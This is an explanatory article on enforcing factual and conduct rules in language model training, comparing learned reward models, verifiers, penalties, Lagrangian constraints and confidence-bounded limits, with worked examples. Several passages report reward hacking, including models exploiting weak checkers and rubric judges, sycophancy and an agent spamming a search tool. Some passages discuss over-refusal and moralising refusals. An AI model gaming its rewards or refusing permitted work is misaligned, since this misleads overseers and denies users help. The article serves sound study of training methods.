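# Constraints versus learned rewards for factuality and rules in language model training

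## What does it mean to enforce a rule while training a language model?

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of a word, and so to every possible answer. Developers first train it on a large body of documents, then usually on example answers written by people, and then by rewarding some of its own answers over others. Much of the effort to make a model follow rules goes into that last stage. The rules may concern truth, such as stating no falsehoods, or conduct, such as withholding certain instructions or not lecturing. Developers can collect examples of good behaviour and train a second network to score answers the way people would. They can also check each answer against the rule with something outside the model, such as a program or a search of reference works.

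An assistant for health questions might have two rules. It must state nothing false, and it must never criticise the user when refusing. If someone asks whether antibiotics will cure a cold, the right answer is no, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria. If someone asks how to get opioid painkillers without a prescription, "I can't help with that, but a pharmacist can talk you through other pain relief" obeys the second rule, while "You should know better than to ask" breaks it. Medical literature settles most disputes about whether a statement is false, but whether a refusal criticises the user depends on how it comes across, and reasonable people will disagree about borderline cases.

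### Learning a reward from comparisons

Nobody has a formula for a good health answer, so the standard method asks people to compare. They read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then train a reward model on many such pairs: a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The usual recipe, which Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, set out in full, turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

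P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the polite refusal scores 2 and the scolding one scores 0, the formula predicts that about 88 percent of labellers will pick the polite one. Training adjusts the network until predictions like this fit the labels. Only the gap between scores matters, so adding ten to every score would not change the predictions. A learned reward therefore ranks answers, but no particular score marks the point where an answer breaks a rule.

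The formula also assumes that the labels reflect one consistent ordering, but a group of people may not have one. Zeng and colleagues give an example with three people and three answers. Each person ranks the answers consistently, yet two people prefer the first answer to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first. No set of scores can reproduce these majority preferences.

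In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the language model is called the *policy*, meaning a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an update raises the probability of answers that scored better than expected and lowers the rest. The common algorithms differ mainly in how they calculate the expected score. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains another network, the critic, to predict the score from the text so far, and clips each update to limit how much a single batch can change the policy.

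GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) doesn't use the critic. It samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose the policy writes four answers to the cold question and only one passes a fact-check, earning 1 while the others earn 0. The passing answer then gets a weight of about +1.7 in the update, and each failing answer gets about −0.6. If all four fail, every reward equals the average and the group gives no training signal, which is a problem for strict checks early in training.

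A policy trained only to raise its score could drift into producing text no person would want to read. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. If the penalty has weight β, the ideal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(reward/β). For example, suppose there are two possible answers, equally likely at the start, with rewards of 1 and 0. The better answer ends up with a probability of 73 percent when β = 1 and above 99 percent when β = 0.2. An answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero, however high its reward.

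DPO (direct preference optimisation) inverts that formula. Since the reward and the ideal policy determine each other, a developer can skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly on the pairs, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one than it was in the starting model. This saves memory and avoids generating new answers during training. It also removes a safeguard, as Zeng and colleagues show with a toy case. The starting model splits its probability evenly between answers A and B and never produces C, and the only label says that A beats B. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can't move any probability to C. DPO's loss reaches its minimum once B's probability is zero, so the policy may put most of its probability on C, which nobody has rated. In the health assistant, C could be a confident falsehood. Zeng and colleagues cite a comparison on assistant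 dialogues in which GPT-4, used as the judge, preferred the PPO model's answer 42 percent of the time and the DPO model's 30 percent, with the rest tied. Both methods are forms of preference optimisation, meaning any training towards answers that people or AI judges prefer.

### Three separate choices

A developer who wants to add a fact-check to training must decide where the training signal comes from, how to combine it with the model's other training goals, and when to apply it.

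The judgment of whether an answer breaks a rule can come from a program, a language model or a trained reward model. A program could compare every dose in an answer with a table of licensed doses, or search refusals for scolding phrases, but programs tend to be too literal. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that rule-based checkers for mathematics almost never pass a wrong answer but reject 7 to 14 percent of right ones on average, and roughly half of right ones on general-science questions. For free prose, a checker can split the answer into claims and search a medical library for support; the share of claims that the evidence supports is the answer's factual precision. A developer can also give the rule to a general-purpose language model and ask whether the answer breaks it. Such an LLM judge often works through a rubric, a list of weighted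 criteria for the prompt, each marked met or not met. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that rubrics extend training to tasks where correctness isn't binary, but make it depend heavily on the grader. Some judges in Gupta and Joshi's review approved a response consisting of a single colon. A third option is to collect a few thousand pairs of refusals and train a reward model on them to learn what criticism sounds like.

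Programs, evidence searches and prompted LLM judges all count as *verifiers*, because each tests an answer against a stated criterion. A reward model instead learns from examples, without a stated criterion. The distinction is less clear in practice, because the language model behind an LLM judge has usually been through preference training itself, and its judgments partly reflect the preferences it learned there.

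The rules must also be combined with another objective, usually a helpfulness score. An assistant that politely declines every question states nothing false and criticises nobody, so training on the two rules alone would lead to over-refusal, meaning refusals of requests the rules allow.

The simplest way is a sum. Zeng and colleagues describe one from a reproduction of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model: 1 point for the right format and −1 for the wrong one, plus 2 points for a correct answer, −1.5 for a mismatch and −2 for an answer the program can't read. A correct answer in the wrong format therefore earns 1, and a wrong answer in perfect format earns −0.5. Every sum fixes exchange rates like these, whether or not anyone thought about them. A gate works differently, withholding all or most of the reward from an answer that fails the check. With invented helpfulness scores for two answers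 to the cold question, the difference looks like this:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Sum, penalty 0.2 | Sum, penalty 0.5 | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and detailed, one false claim | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Plain and correct | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With the small penalty, training favours the falsehood.

The table has no column for constraints because a constraint limits violations across all the policy's answers rather than scoring each one. For example, training might maximise helpfulness while allowing false claims in at most one answer in a hundred. It raises the weight on violations (a Lagrange multiplier) when the violation rate is above the limit and lowers the weight when the rate is below it. Such a constraint tolerates some falsehoods as long as their rate stays within the limit, whereas a gate penalises every falsehood it detects but doesn't limit how many remain. KL divergence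 can be controlled either through a penalty with weight β or through a fixed limit that the policy may not exceed.

When rewards are added together, a new one can weaken another without anyone noticing. In its 2025 review of a ChatGPT update that had made the model sycophantic, OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A gate, which gives a reward only when a condition is met, can instead withhold too much. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's account of training on one or a few graphics cards, Verma (2026) recommends rewarding intermediate steps only when the whole task succeeds, so that a model can't collect rewards for the steps alone. But Verma warns against a hard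 gate at the start of training, because a model that can't yet pass it will get no reward to learn from.

The last choice is whether to run the check during training or when the model answers. A check during training changes the policy, and the finished model then runs without it. At answer time, the system can instead draw sixteen answers and show the one with the best score (best-of-n sampling), or block an answer that fails, without changing the policy. For the health assistant, the evidence search could run once over millions of training answers, or on every answer before a user sees it. Checking every answer takes time and money, but when a regulator lowers a recommended dose, the developer can edit the table and the change takes effect the same day. A developer can also do both, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which describes the company's published rules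 for its models, treats trained behaviour as one layer of safety alongside monitoring and policy enforcement.

Developers often change these choices together, which makes comparisons hard to interpret. Suppose a team had been adding a reward model's score to the total, replaces it with a fact-checker used as a gate, and finds fewer false claims. The improvement may come from the fact-checker or from the gate. To separate the two effects, the team needs two more runs: one that adds the fact-checker's score to the total and one that uses the reward model's score as a gate. Because the choices are separate, "constraint" and "learned reward" aren't opposites. A developer can put a constraint on a trained network's score or include a program's verdict in a weighted sum. OpenAI's rule-based rewards of 2024 added grades on written rules to a reward model's score.

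### When the score rises and the quality does not

Reward hacking happens when the trained reward rises while the quality it stands for stalls or falls. Suppose labellers tend to prefer refusals that open with a sympathetic line. The reward model learns this preference, and training soon makes the assistant open every response with "I'm so sorry you're dealing with this", even an answer about sunscreen. The reward rises, although some refusals still scold the user in the second sentence.

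Programs that check a model's output can be exploited in the same way. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) deliberately constructs a small example. A model must translate six digits into a string of twelve, using a rule table in the prompt, but the checker reads only the last two digits of the string. A model that gets only those two digits right receives the same reward as one that gets all twelve right.

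OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins frequently in their answers. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality that unintentionally favoured creature metaphors. That personality produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, and the habit spread to other modes. OpenAI concluded that models can apply behaviour rewarded in one situation to unrelated ones.

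The classic measurements date from 2022 and models of the GPT-3 generation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed far more human labels than they could afford, so they let a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters play the human. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from the labels. The researchers then optimised against the small models and watched the gold score, which rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-n sampling the curve followed

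gold score = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β has nothing to do with the KL weight above). The peak comes at d = α/2β, and everything past it makes the answers worse by the gold standard.

Gao and colleagues show that if a small reward model were the gold model plus well-behaved random noise, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score, but more slowly. The gold score fell instead, so the proxy's error was more than that kind of noise. A KL penalty didn't help much. In their reinforcement learning runs, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early, though they cautioned that this result might be sensitive to training settings.

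*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), by Rafailov and colleagues, later found the same kind of curve in DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model to exploit. Correcting for answer length did not remove it. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much more optimisation extra preference data can support. They found that the attainable gain grows roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL budget. The smaller of log M and K sets the limit, and adding data raises log M slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, raises √log M by only about 40 percent. The form fitted their experiments closely, although a plain log M fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. They again used a large reward model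 in place of human judges, and they selected or reweighted sampled answers without training a policy, so the law still needs to be tested under ordinary reinforcement learning.

Models can also learn to exploit prompted judges. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and science questions with a weak judge, which agreed with a reference panel on 76 to 82 percent of verdicts, and a strong one, which agreed on 92 percent. It then measured how often the panel disagreed when the training judge ruled that a model had newly learned to satisfy a criterion. The panel rejected a smaller share of these gains with the strong judge, but it still rejected some throughout training. Gupta and Joshi's review suggests that accuracy alone is a poor guide because a checker's random mistakes mostly slow learning down, while a mistake the policy can learn to trigger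 may stall or wreck a run even if it is rare at first.

### The case for each side

The strongest argument for external checks is that people can read them. A doctor, lawyer or regulator can look at a table of doses or a sentence about not criticising users and say what is wrong with it. A developer can then correct it without collecting thousands of new comparisons, although changing a check that acts only in training still requires retraining the policy. OpenAI adds that a public rule lets outsiders tell whether a model's behaviour is intended or a mistake. Its rules come with examples, including one that bears directly on the health assistant's second rule. In that example, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should supply the plan, and an answer that opens with ethical questions for the user counts as a violation. OpenAI also argues that more intelligent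 models would still need such rules, because intelligence doesn't settle which trade-offs between values to make.

A program that runs a test also "can't be flattered the way a learned scorer can", Verma writes. An answer with the wrong dose fails the check, however warm its tone. But Verma limits the claim to cases where passing the check *is* the goal. When he rewarded a search agent for word overlap with the reference answer, which a program computes exactly, the agent spammed its search tool until the run collapsed.

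There is also a strong case for learned rewards, because they can penalize faults that nobody thought to write a rule against. Zeng and colleagues recount that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned from rule-based rewards alone, mixed languages within its answers, and no rule required it to stick to one. The developers fixed this with later stages of example-based and preference-based training. Any list of scolding phrases will have similar gaps. "Most people would have asked their doctor first" matches nothing on the list but is still scolding, and a reward model trained on enough refusals has a fair chance of giving it a lower score.

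Rigid rules may also do damage beyond the cases they cover. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character the AI company Anthropic wants for its models, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) grant that clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and leave less room for manipulation, but they still generally favour judgement. They give the example of a model trained always to recommend professional help on emotional topics, even when that doesn't serve the person. Such a model might generalise to being the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the user. They present this as their current understanding of how training works and report no experiment to support it.

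Learned rewards may also fail to generalise as intended. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer et al. (2026) cite the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right rather than to seek the coin. A reward model whose labellers saw only gentle refusals of drug requests could likewise learn more about drug requests than about gentleness.

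Neither argument holds for both of the assistant's rules. For the first rule, a search of the medical evidence is closer to the goal than a preference score, because whether antibiotics cure colds doesn't depend on what labellers think, and labellers who don't know the answer may well reward a confident mistake. For the second rule, people's reactions are the nearest thing to a standard, because whether a refusal criticises someone is largely a matter of how people take it, and the list of forbidden phrases is a proxy for those reactions.

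## When does a constraint do something a penalty does not?

A developer who has chosen an evidence search to catch false claims still has to decide how its verdicts enter training. Written as a constraint, the goal is to

maximise E[r] subject to E[c] ≤ d.

Here r is an answer's reward, such as its helpfulness score, and c is its cost, which in the simplest case is 1 if the answer breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't. E is the average over prompts and the policy's answers to them. The limit is d, so with a 0-or-1 cost, d = 0.1 allows one answer in ten to break the rule. The cost can also be a graded score, as in Safe RLHF, which trains one network to score helpfulness and another to score harm. Most versions also subtract a KL penalty from the reward.

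The usual way to solve this problem is to fold the limit into the objective, which gives the Lagrangian:

L = E[r] − λ(E[c] − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ is the price of a violation, in units of reward. Training adjusts the policy to raise L, and after each batch of answers it also adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(E[c] − d))

The step size η controls how fast the penalty weight changes. Suppose at most 10 percent of answers may break the rule, and η is 5. If 30 percent of the latest answers break it, the weight rises by 1, and if none do, it falls by 0.5. The weight can't go below zero, because a negative weight would reward violations. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, point out that a fixed penalty is the same procedure with a step size of zero, so the weight stays at the developer's first guess.

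Ramirez and colleagues show that constraints and penalties have the same solution in convex problems (roughly, those where a point halfway between two solutions is at least as good as their average), provided the penalty equals the right multiplier. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem. Even so, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that for a general enough class of policies, fixed penalty weights and constraints give the same best trade-offs between reward and cost. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) infers that a constrained problem is no harder than an unconstrained one, apart from the relatively simple task of finding the right multipliers. But training with a penalty can reach the best value of L without singling out the policy the developer wants.

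### Two answers and a budget

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. Answer A scores 10 and breaks the rule, and answer B scores 6 and keeps it. We leave out the KL penalty for now. A penalty of λ per violation reduces A's score to 10 − λ, so the best policy always gives A if λ is under 4 and always gives B if λ is over 4. If a constraint instead limits violations to 10 percent of answers, the best policy gives A 10 percent of the time, for an average reward of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4.

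No fixed penalty singles out that mixture. The correct multiplier is 4, but with that multiplier L equals 6.4 for every mixture, including all A and all B. Ramirez and colleagues prove a similar result for a smooth problem with a continuous range of solutions. Every penalty on one side of a threshold produces a solution that disregards the limit, and every penalty on the other side removes all violations but reduces performance more than necessary.

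Hardly anyone would want a tenth of answers to contain false medical claims, but a limit above zero makes more sense when the checker makes mistakes. If the evidence search wrongly flags 5 percent of correct answers, a limit of zero would train the policy to avoid saying some true things.

The designs also respond differently when the rewards change. A developer might retrain the reward model halfway through, or the policy might find a way of phrasing A that the reward model overrates. Suppose A's score drifts up to 14:

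| Design | A scores 10 | A scores 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 3 | always A | always A |
| Penalty of 5 | always B | always A |
| Limit of 10% | A in 10% of answers, multiplier 4 | A in 10% of answers, multiplier 8 |
| Gate | always B | always B |

The penalty of 5 used to be large enough to prevent A, but it no longer is, because A still scores 9 after the deduction. The multiplier rises to 8 to match the new gap between the scores. The gate gives A zero reward whatever its score, so the drift doesn't change that reward.

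However, the multiplier takes time to reach the right value. Suppose η is 1 and the policy adapts fully after each update. While the multiplier is below 8, the policy always gives A and each update raises the multiplier by 0.9, so getting from 4 to above 8 takes five updates. The policy then switches to B, and the multiplier falls by 0.1 per update until the policy prefers A again. From then on, about one round in ten produces A. The violation rate averages 10 percent over training, but the policy at any moment gives only A or only B, and the developer has to release one policy. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to Lagrangian training in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, because its guarantee covers only the average over training iterations. They add that averaging the parameters of a large model isn't possible. Ramirez and colleagues suggest damping the swings with a controller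 that responds to the current violation as well as the accumulated total. In their smooth problem, this reached the right solution at every limit they tested.

A KL penalty also removes the jump between extremes. If A and B start out equally likely, the odds of A under the best policy are e^((4−λ)/β), which change smoothly with λ. With β = 1, a fixed penalty of about 6.2 gives A exactly 10 percent of the time, so the penalty and the constraint now have the same solution. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) base a training method on this in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*. They derive a formula that lets a developer estimate the right λ from the starting model's answers and then train once with λ fixed.

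The equivalence depends on setting the right penalty and on the rewards not changing. If A's reward rises to 14, its share of answers rises to 86 percent despite the penalty of 6.2. The margin for error also shrinks as β decreases. To keep A between 5 and 20 percent of answers, the penalty can be anywhere from 5.4 to 6.9 when β = 1, but must be between 4.14 and 4.29 when β = 0.1.

Another kind of fixed penalty applies only to violations above the limit. Pandit and colleagues subtract λ × max(0, E[c] − d) from the reward. With this penalty, any λ above 4 gives exactly the 10 percent mixture in the two-answer example without a KL penalty, and a λ of 10 works both before and after the drift. Pandit and colleagues also prove that if no reward is larger than R, a λ of R/ε keeps the excess over the limit to at most ε. So a developer can meet a limit without adjusting the multiplier during training,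 as long as λ is large enough and training measures the violation rate across a batch instead of penalizing each bad answer separately. Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties on the excess from their criticism.

### Choosing a limit or choosing a price

Constraints are useful in practice because a developer usually knows what violation rate is acceptable but has little idea which penalty will produce it. Ramirez and colleagues trained a small classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70 percent. They tried 20 penalties spanning six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for updating a multiplier, 15 reached the target. The constrained classifier was 84 percent accurate, compared with 74 percent for the penalised one that came closest to the target. They acknowledged that a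 finer search might have found a penalty that worked. In another experiment, which required half of a network's weights to be zero, finding a suitable penalty took seven training runs, while a constrained method can solve the problem in one.

Neither experiment involved a language model. Huang and colleagues say the usual multiplier methods require a lot of computation and are often unstable for language models, so they fix the multiplier in advance.

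Ramirez and colleagues also argue that a stated limit makes a developer easier to hold to account. An auditor can test whether a finished model makes false claims in at most 1 percent of answers, but a penalty of 5 doesn't specify an error rate to test. Raising the limit from 1 to 2 percent visibly changes the requirement, while cutting the penalty from 5 to 4.5 relaxes the rule but looks like routine tuning. A multiplier that never stops rising can also serve as a warning, since it often means that the policy can't meet the limit.

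A penalty suits a quantity better than a constraint does when developers want to discourage it but have no clear threshold for it. The health assistant's rule about criticising users may be an example, because its borderline cases are disputed. A model that meets a constraint's limit on the training prompts may also not meet it on new ones, though a penalty has the same weakness.

### What an average hides

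Suppose the limit on false claims is 5 percent, and 5 percent of the health assistant's prompts ask about medicine doses for children. A policy that gets all those doses wrong and makes no other mistakes meets the limit exactly.

Training can push a policy towards this kind of concentration. Once the multiplier settles, the policy gains from breaking the rule on every prompt where the violation earns more extra reward than the multiplier subtracts. Violations therefore gather where the reward for them is highest. If labellers prefer a confident figure to "check with a pharmacist", the violations that the limit allows may well occur in answers about doses. A developer can give each topic its own limit and multiplier, and Ramirez and colleagues cite work that applied fairness constraints across 100 sub-groups. But the developer has to think of each topic beforehand and collect enough prompts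 about it to measure a violation rate.

Another problem with graded costs is that safe answers with negative costs can offset unsafe ones in the average. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". In their example, where any cost above zero is unsafe, a safe answer has a cost of −10 and an unsafe one has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the pair meets a limit of zero. They also describe a model whose average cost was already under the limit while nearly half its answers were unsafe.

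One remedy is to replace negative costs with zero before averaging. An extra-safe answer then can't offset a harmful one, so requiring the average to be zero means requiring every answer to be safe. But a language model gives almost every possible text some probability, so the average never quite reaches zero and the multiplier has no natural value to settle at. In practice, the method can make unsafe answers rarer but not eliminate them.

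An average also treats one disaster as equal to many trivial faults, so a cost of 1,000 on one prompt in a thousand counts the same as a cost of 1 on every prompt. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the whole spread of costs with that of a reference model. Ideally, the new policy's median answer would be no worse than the reference's median, and the same would hold for the worst 1 percent and every other point. Developers can put more weight on the worst answers, and probably should for a medical assistant. The version used in training is weaker than this ideal because it adds up the improvements and ignores the points where costs rose. A large gain among mild answers could in principle satisfy it while the worst answers got worse. The paper acknowledges that the measure alone doesn't guarantee an improvement at every point.

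Developers also have to estimate the average cost from a sample. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, hold back some prompts for a final test. They train under a stricter limit than the actual one, then use the held-back prompts to calculate an upper confidence bound on the average cost. If the bound is above the actual limit, the procedure returns no model, and the developer might go back to the old model.

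For example, with a limit of 10 percent and a confidence level of 95 percent, a policy that breaks the rule on 80 of 1,000 test prompts passes because its upper bound is 9.4 percent. With 90 violations, the bound is 10.5 percent and the policy fails, even though its measured rate of 9 percent is below the limit. A policy with 8 violations in 100 prompts also fails, because the smaller sample raises the bound to 12.5 percent.

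According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), these methods, known as Seldonian algorithms, are appealing because users can state a limit, such as a 5 percent chance of harm, instead of tuning penalty weights. The limit is separate from the confidence level, which sets how often the procedure may wrongly approve a policy. Even at high confidence, a policy that gets only the children's doses wrong can easily pass if the limit is 10 percent, because the limit applies to an average over all patients.

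The strictest kind of limit applies to every answer. *Saute RL* (2022) calls a constraint that holds with probability one much stronger than a limit on the average or on the average of the worst cases. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) applies such a constraint while the model is writing. Each answer starts with a budget that unsafe text uses up. Once it runs out, every continuation gets an infinite penalty, or in practice a very large one, so the system looks for a different way to continue.

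Their proof covers an exact solution to this problem, but the working system approximates it with a small trained network and a search over possible continuations. The system reached a safety rate of 100 percent on Beaver-7B-v3 but 91.04 percent on Alpaca-7B, so the guarantee didn't fully hold in practice. The method leaves the trained model unchanged, so it has to run on every answer. Pandit and colleagues chose not to enforce their limit on each answer during training because they consider it brittle to optimise against the worst of all possible responses, as that would require.

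### Training against a pass-or-fail check

Some checks return only a pass or a fail, such as one that rewards an answer only if it contains no factual error. For these checks, the exact effect of training with a KL penalty follows from the earlier formula for the ideal policy.

For a single prompt, let p(y) be the starting model's probability of answer y, and q(y) the new policy's. Training maximises

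E_q[r] − β KL(q‖p),

where E_q is the average over answers from q. Now define a candidate policy

q\*(y) = p(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(q\*(y)/p(y)) + β ln Z. Putting this in place of r turns the objective into

β ln Z − β KL(q‖q\*).

The first term doesn't depend on q. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when q and q\* are the same, so q\* is the unique best policy.

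Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this formula as Bayes' rule. The starting model is the prior, e^(r/β) is the evidence and the ideal policy is the posterior. On this view, the KL penalty makes the goal a distribution over answers. Without it, the best policy would give only the highest-scoring answer, or divide its probability among those tied for first. They also use this reading to distinguish two ways training can fail, which are specifying the wrong posterior and approximating the right one badly.

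With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the formula multiplies the probability of every passing answer by e^(1/β), leaves failing answers alone and then rescales. If the starting model passes with probability a, the new pass rate is

a e^(1/β) / (a e^(1/β) + 1 − a).

If 40 percent of the starting model's answers pass, about 83 percent pass after training with β = 0.5, and about 99.99 percent with β = 0.1. As β shrinks towards zero, the policy approaches the starting model conditioned on passing, which is the distribution a developer would get by sampling from the starting model and discarding every failure. If a warm correct answer was twice as likely as a curt correct one before training, it is still twice as likely afterwards. A pass-or-fail reward therefore can't improve any quality that the check ignores, unless that quality is correlated with passing. *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill*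 (2026) points out that at any β above zero, the ideal policy still gives incorrect answers some probability.

The same β can have very different effects on different prompts:

| Initial pass rate | Pass rate with β = 0.5 | Pass rate with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 45% | 99.96% |
| 40% | 83% | 99.99% |

With β = 0.5, a model that starts out nearly always wrong on a topic stays nearly always wrong on it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) therefore suggests choosing a target pass rate and calculating β from it. A target of 90 percent requires a β of about 0.23 if the model starts at 10 percent, and about 0.45 if it starts at 50 percent. The target is then a constraint, and 1/β is its multiplier. Among the policies that pass 90 percent of the time, the ideal one is the closest to the starting model.

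Real training departs from this ideal. GRPO, for example, divides by the standard deviation, which changes the effective size of the reward as the pass rate changes. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives the resulting formula and proves that the pass rate still ends up above where it started. With 40 percent initial compliance and β = 0.5, the formula gives about 97.5 percent after one full round of optimisation and more than 99.99 percent after two. The 83 percent figure above therefore applies only when training does not rescale the reward.

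The policy can also lose variety. A network may be unable to represent the starting model conditioned on passing the check, and Dymetman argues that a very small β then pushes it towards a few answers that it can reliably get past the check. In a toy model with 27 possible sequences, nine of which passed, a β of 0.1 left 97 percent of the probability on one sequence, although the same kind of model could have come much closer to the ideal distribution. Dymetman presents this as a qualitative prediction and doesn't claim to have proved it for models in general. The health assistant, for example, might give one stock reply to every question about colds.

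### When the check is wrong

All of these results concern the cost that the checker assigns. Huang and colleagues prove that a policy trained with an imperfect safety model may violate the true limit by up to an amount that grows with the model's error. They measure this error on answers from the starting model, so the measure may miss mistakes on kinds of answers that appear only after training.

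A learned cost also makes the limit hard to set. A cost model trained on comparisons, like a reward model, has no natural zero, so "cost at most zero" has no fixed meaning without further labels. Safe RLHF uses such labels, but Pandit and colleagues argue that the comparisons can outweigh them, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of answers. In one of their examples, a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a lock, and the answer is that it can't be done without a lockpick and that the character should call a locksmith or wait. Safe RLHF's cost model rated this harmless reply unsafe. A constraint on that score would train the policy to avoid such replies. Huang and colleagues avoid the need for a zero point by requiring the new policy to beat the starting model by a set margin, a test that depends only on differences between scores.

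Programs and evidence searches give a clear pass or fail, but they can pass wrong answers. Suppose 38 percent of the starting model's answers are correct and pass the evidence search, and another 2 percent are false but also pass. Conditioning on a pass keeps these proportions, so all of the ideal policy's answers pass, but 5 percent of them (2 out of 40) are false. The measured violation rate is zero, which satisfies any limit a developer could set. If training collapses onto a few passing answers, as in Dymetman's toy model, all of them could be false.

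## Do written rules work better applied directly than learned from examples?

The health assistant's second rule is never to criticise a user when refusing. A developer can train a reward model on labellers' judgments of that rule, or have a language model check each of the policy's answers against the written rule. OpenAI researchers argued in 2024 that direct checking is better, because a reward model can fail to learn the rules from labelled examples. Their experiments don't quite test that argument. Later work better supports a related claim, that a grader with a written list of criteria gives a better training signal than one asked for an overall score.

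### Early systems that learned their rules

DeepMind built the chatbot Sparrow in 2022 from its 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and gave it 23 rules, including "Do not make statements which are threatening" and a ban on financial advice. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*) showed paid participants one rule at a time and asked them to try to talk Sparrow into breaking it, then mark whether it had. The team used these labels to train a rule reward model, which takes a dialogue and the text of a rule and estimates the probability that Sparrow broke the rule. They trained a second reward model on people's comparisons of answers to predict which ones people would prefer.

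During reinforcement learning, Sparrow's reward was the sum of a preference score and a rule score, plus programmed rewards for valid and concise answers. The team averaged the rule scores over all the rules and rescaled both parts so that neither would dominate. When they trained on preferences alone, people liked the answers much more, but the model also broke more rules. The finished system generated eight candidate answers and showed the one with the best combined score. When people tried to make it break a particular rule, it did so in 8 percent of conversations.

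Some rules hardly benefited, including those against stereotypes, insults and medical advice. The team had collected less data for these, partly to protect the labellers' well-being. Many of the people who supplied preferences had also never done the rule-rating task, so they may have unknowingly picked answers that broke rules.

One of the Sparrow experiments tested whether a classifier detects rule violations better when it is given the written rules. Glaese and colleagues took 538 adversarial dialogues, held back 30 percent for testing, and trained two classifiers to detect whether a dialogue broke any rule. One learned only from safe-or-unsafe labels. The other was given each rule in turn, and its score for a dialogue was the highest violation probability across the rules. The classifier given the rules had an AUC (the chance of ranking a random rule-breaking dialogue above a random clean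 one) of 0.85, compared with 0.77 for the other. With half the training data, the AUCs were 0.81 and 0.69.

The two classifiers also produced their outputs differently, so the wording of the rules may not explain the whole gap. But both learned from the same labelled dialogues, which suggests that a learned reward can also benefit from having the rules in its input. People agreed with each other more often when asked about specific rules than about harm in general. However, when participants probed for harm of any kind, at least 19 of 566 dialogues contained harms that no specific rule covered.

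Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in the same year, replaced many of the human labels for harmful answers with a language model's. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, a model used a list of written principles to criticise answers and generate preferences between them. Anthropic then trained a reward model on data that included these preferences. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, object that principles such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leave the model to decide what counts as harmful. A company that deploys a chatbot needs much more detailed policies on what to refuse and in what style.

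### Grading each answer against the rules

Mu and colleagues at OpenAI wrote such a policy and built a reward from it. The policy sorts requests into three kinds. A request for criminal advice calls for a hard refusal, which is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A message about self-harm calls for a soft refusal, which also acknowledges the user's feelings. Everything else calls for an answer, including requests that only sound dangerous, such as a request to classify hate speech.

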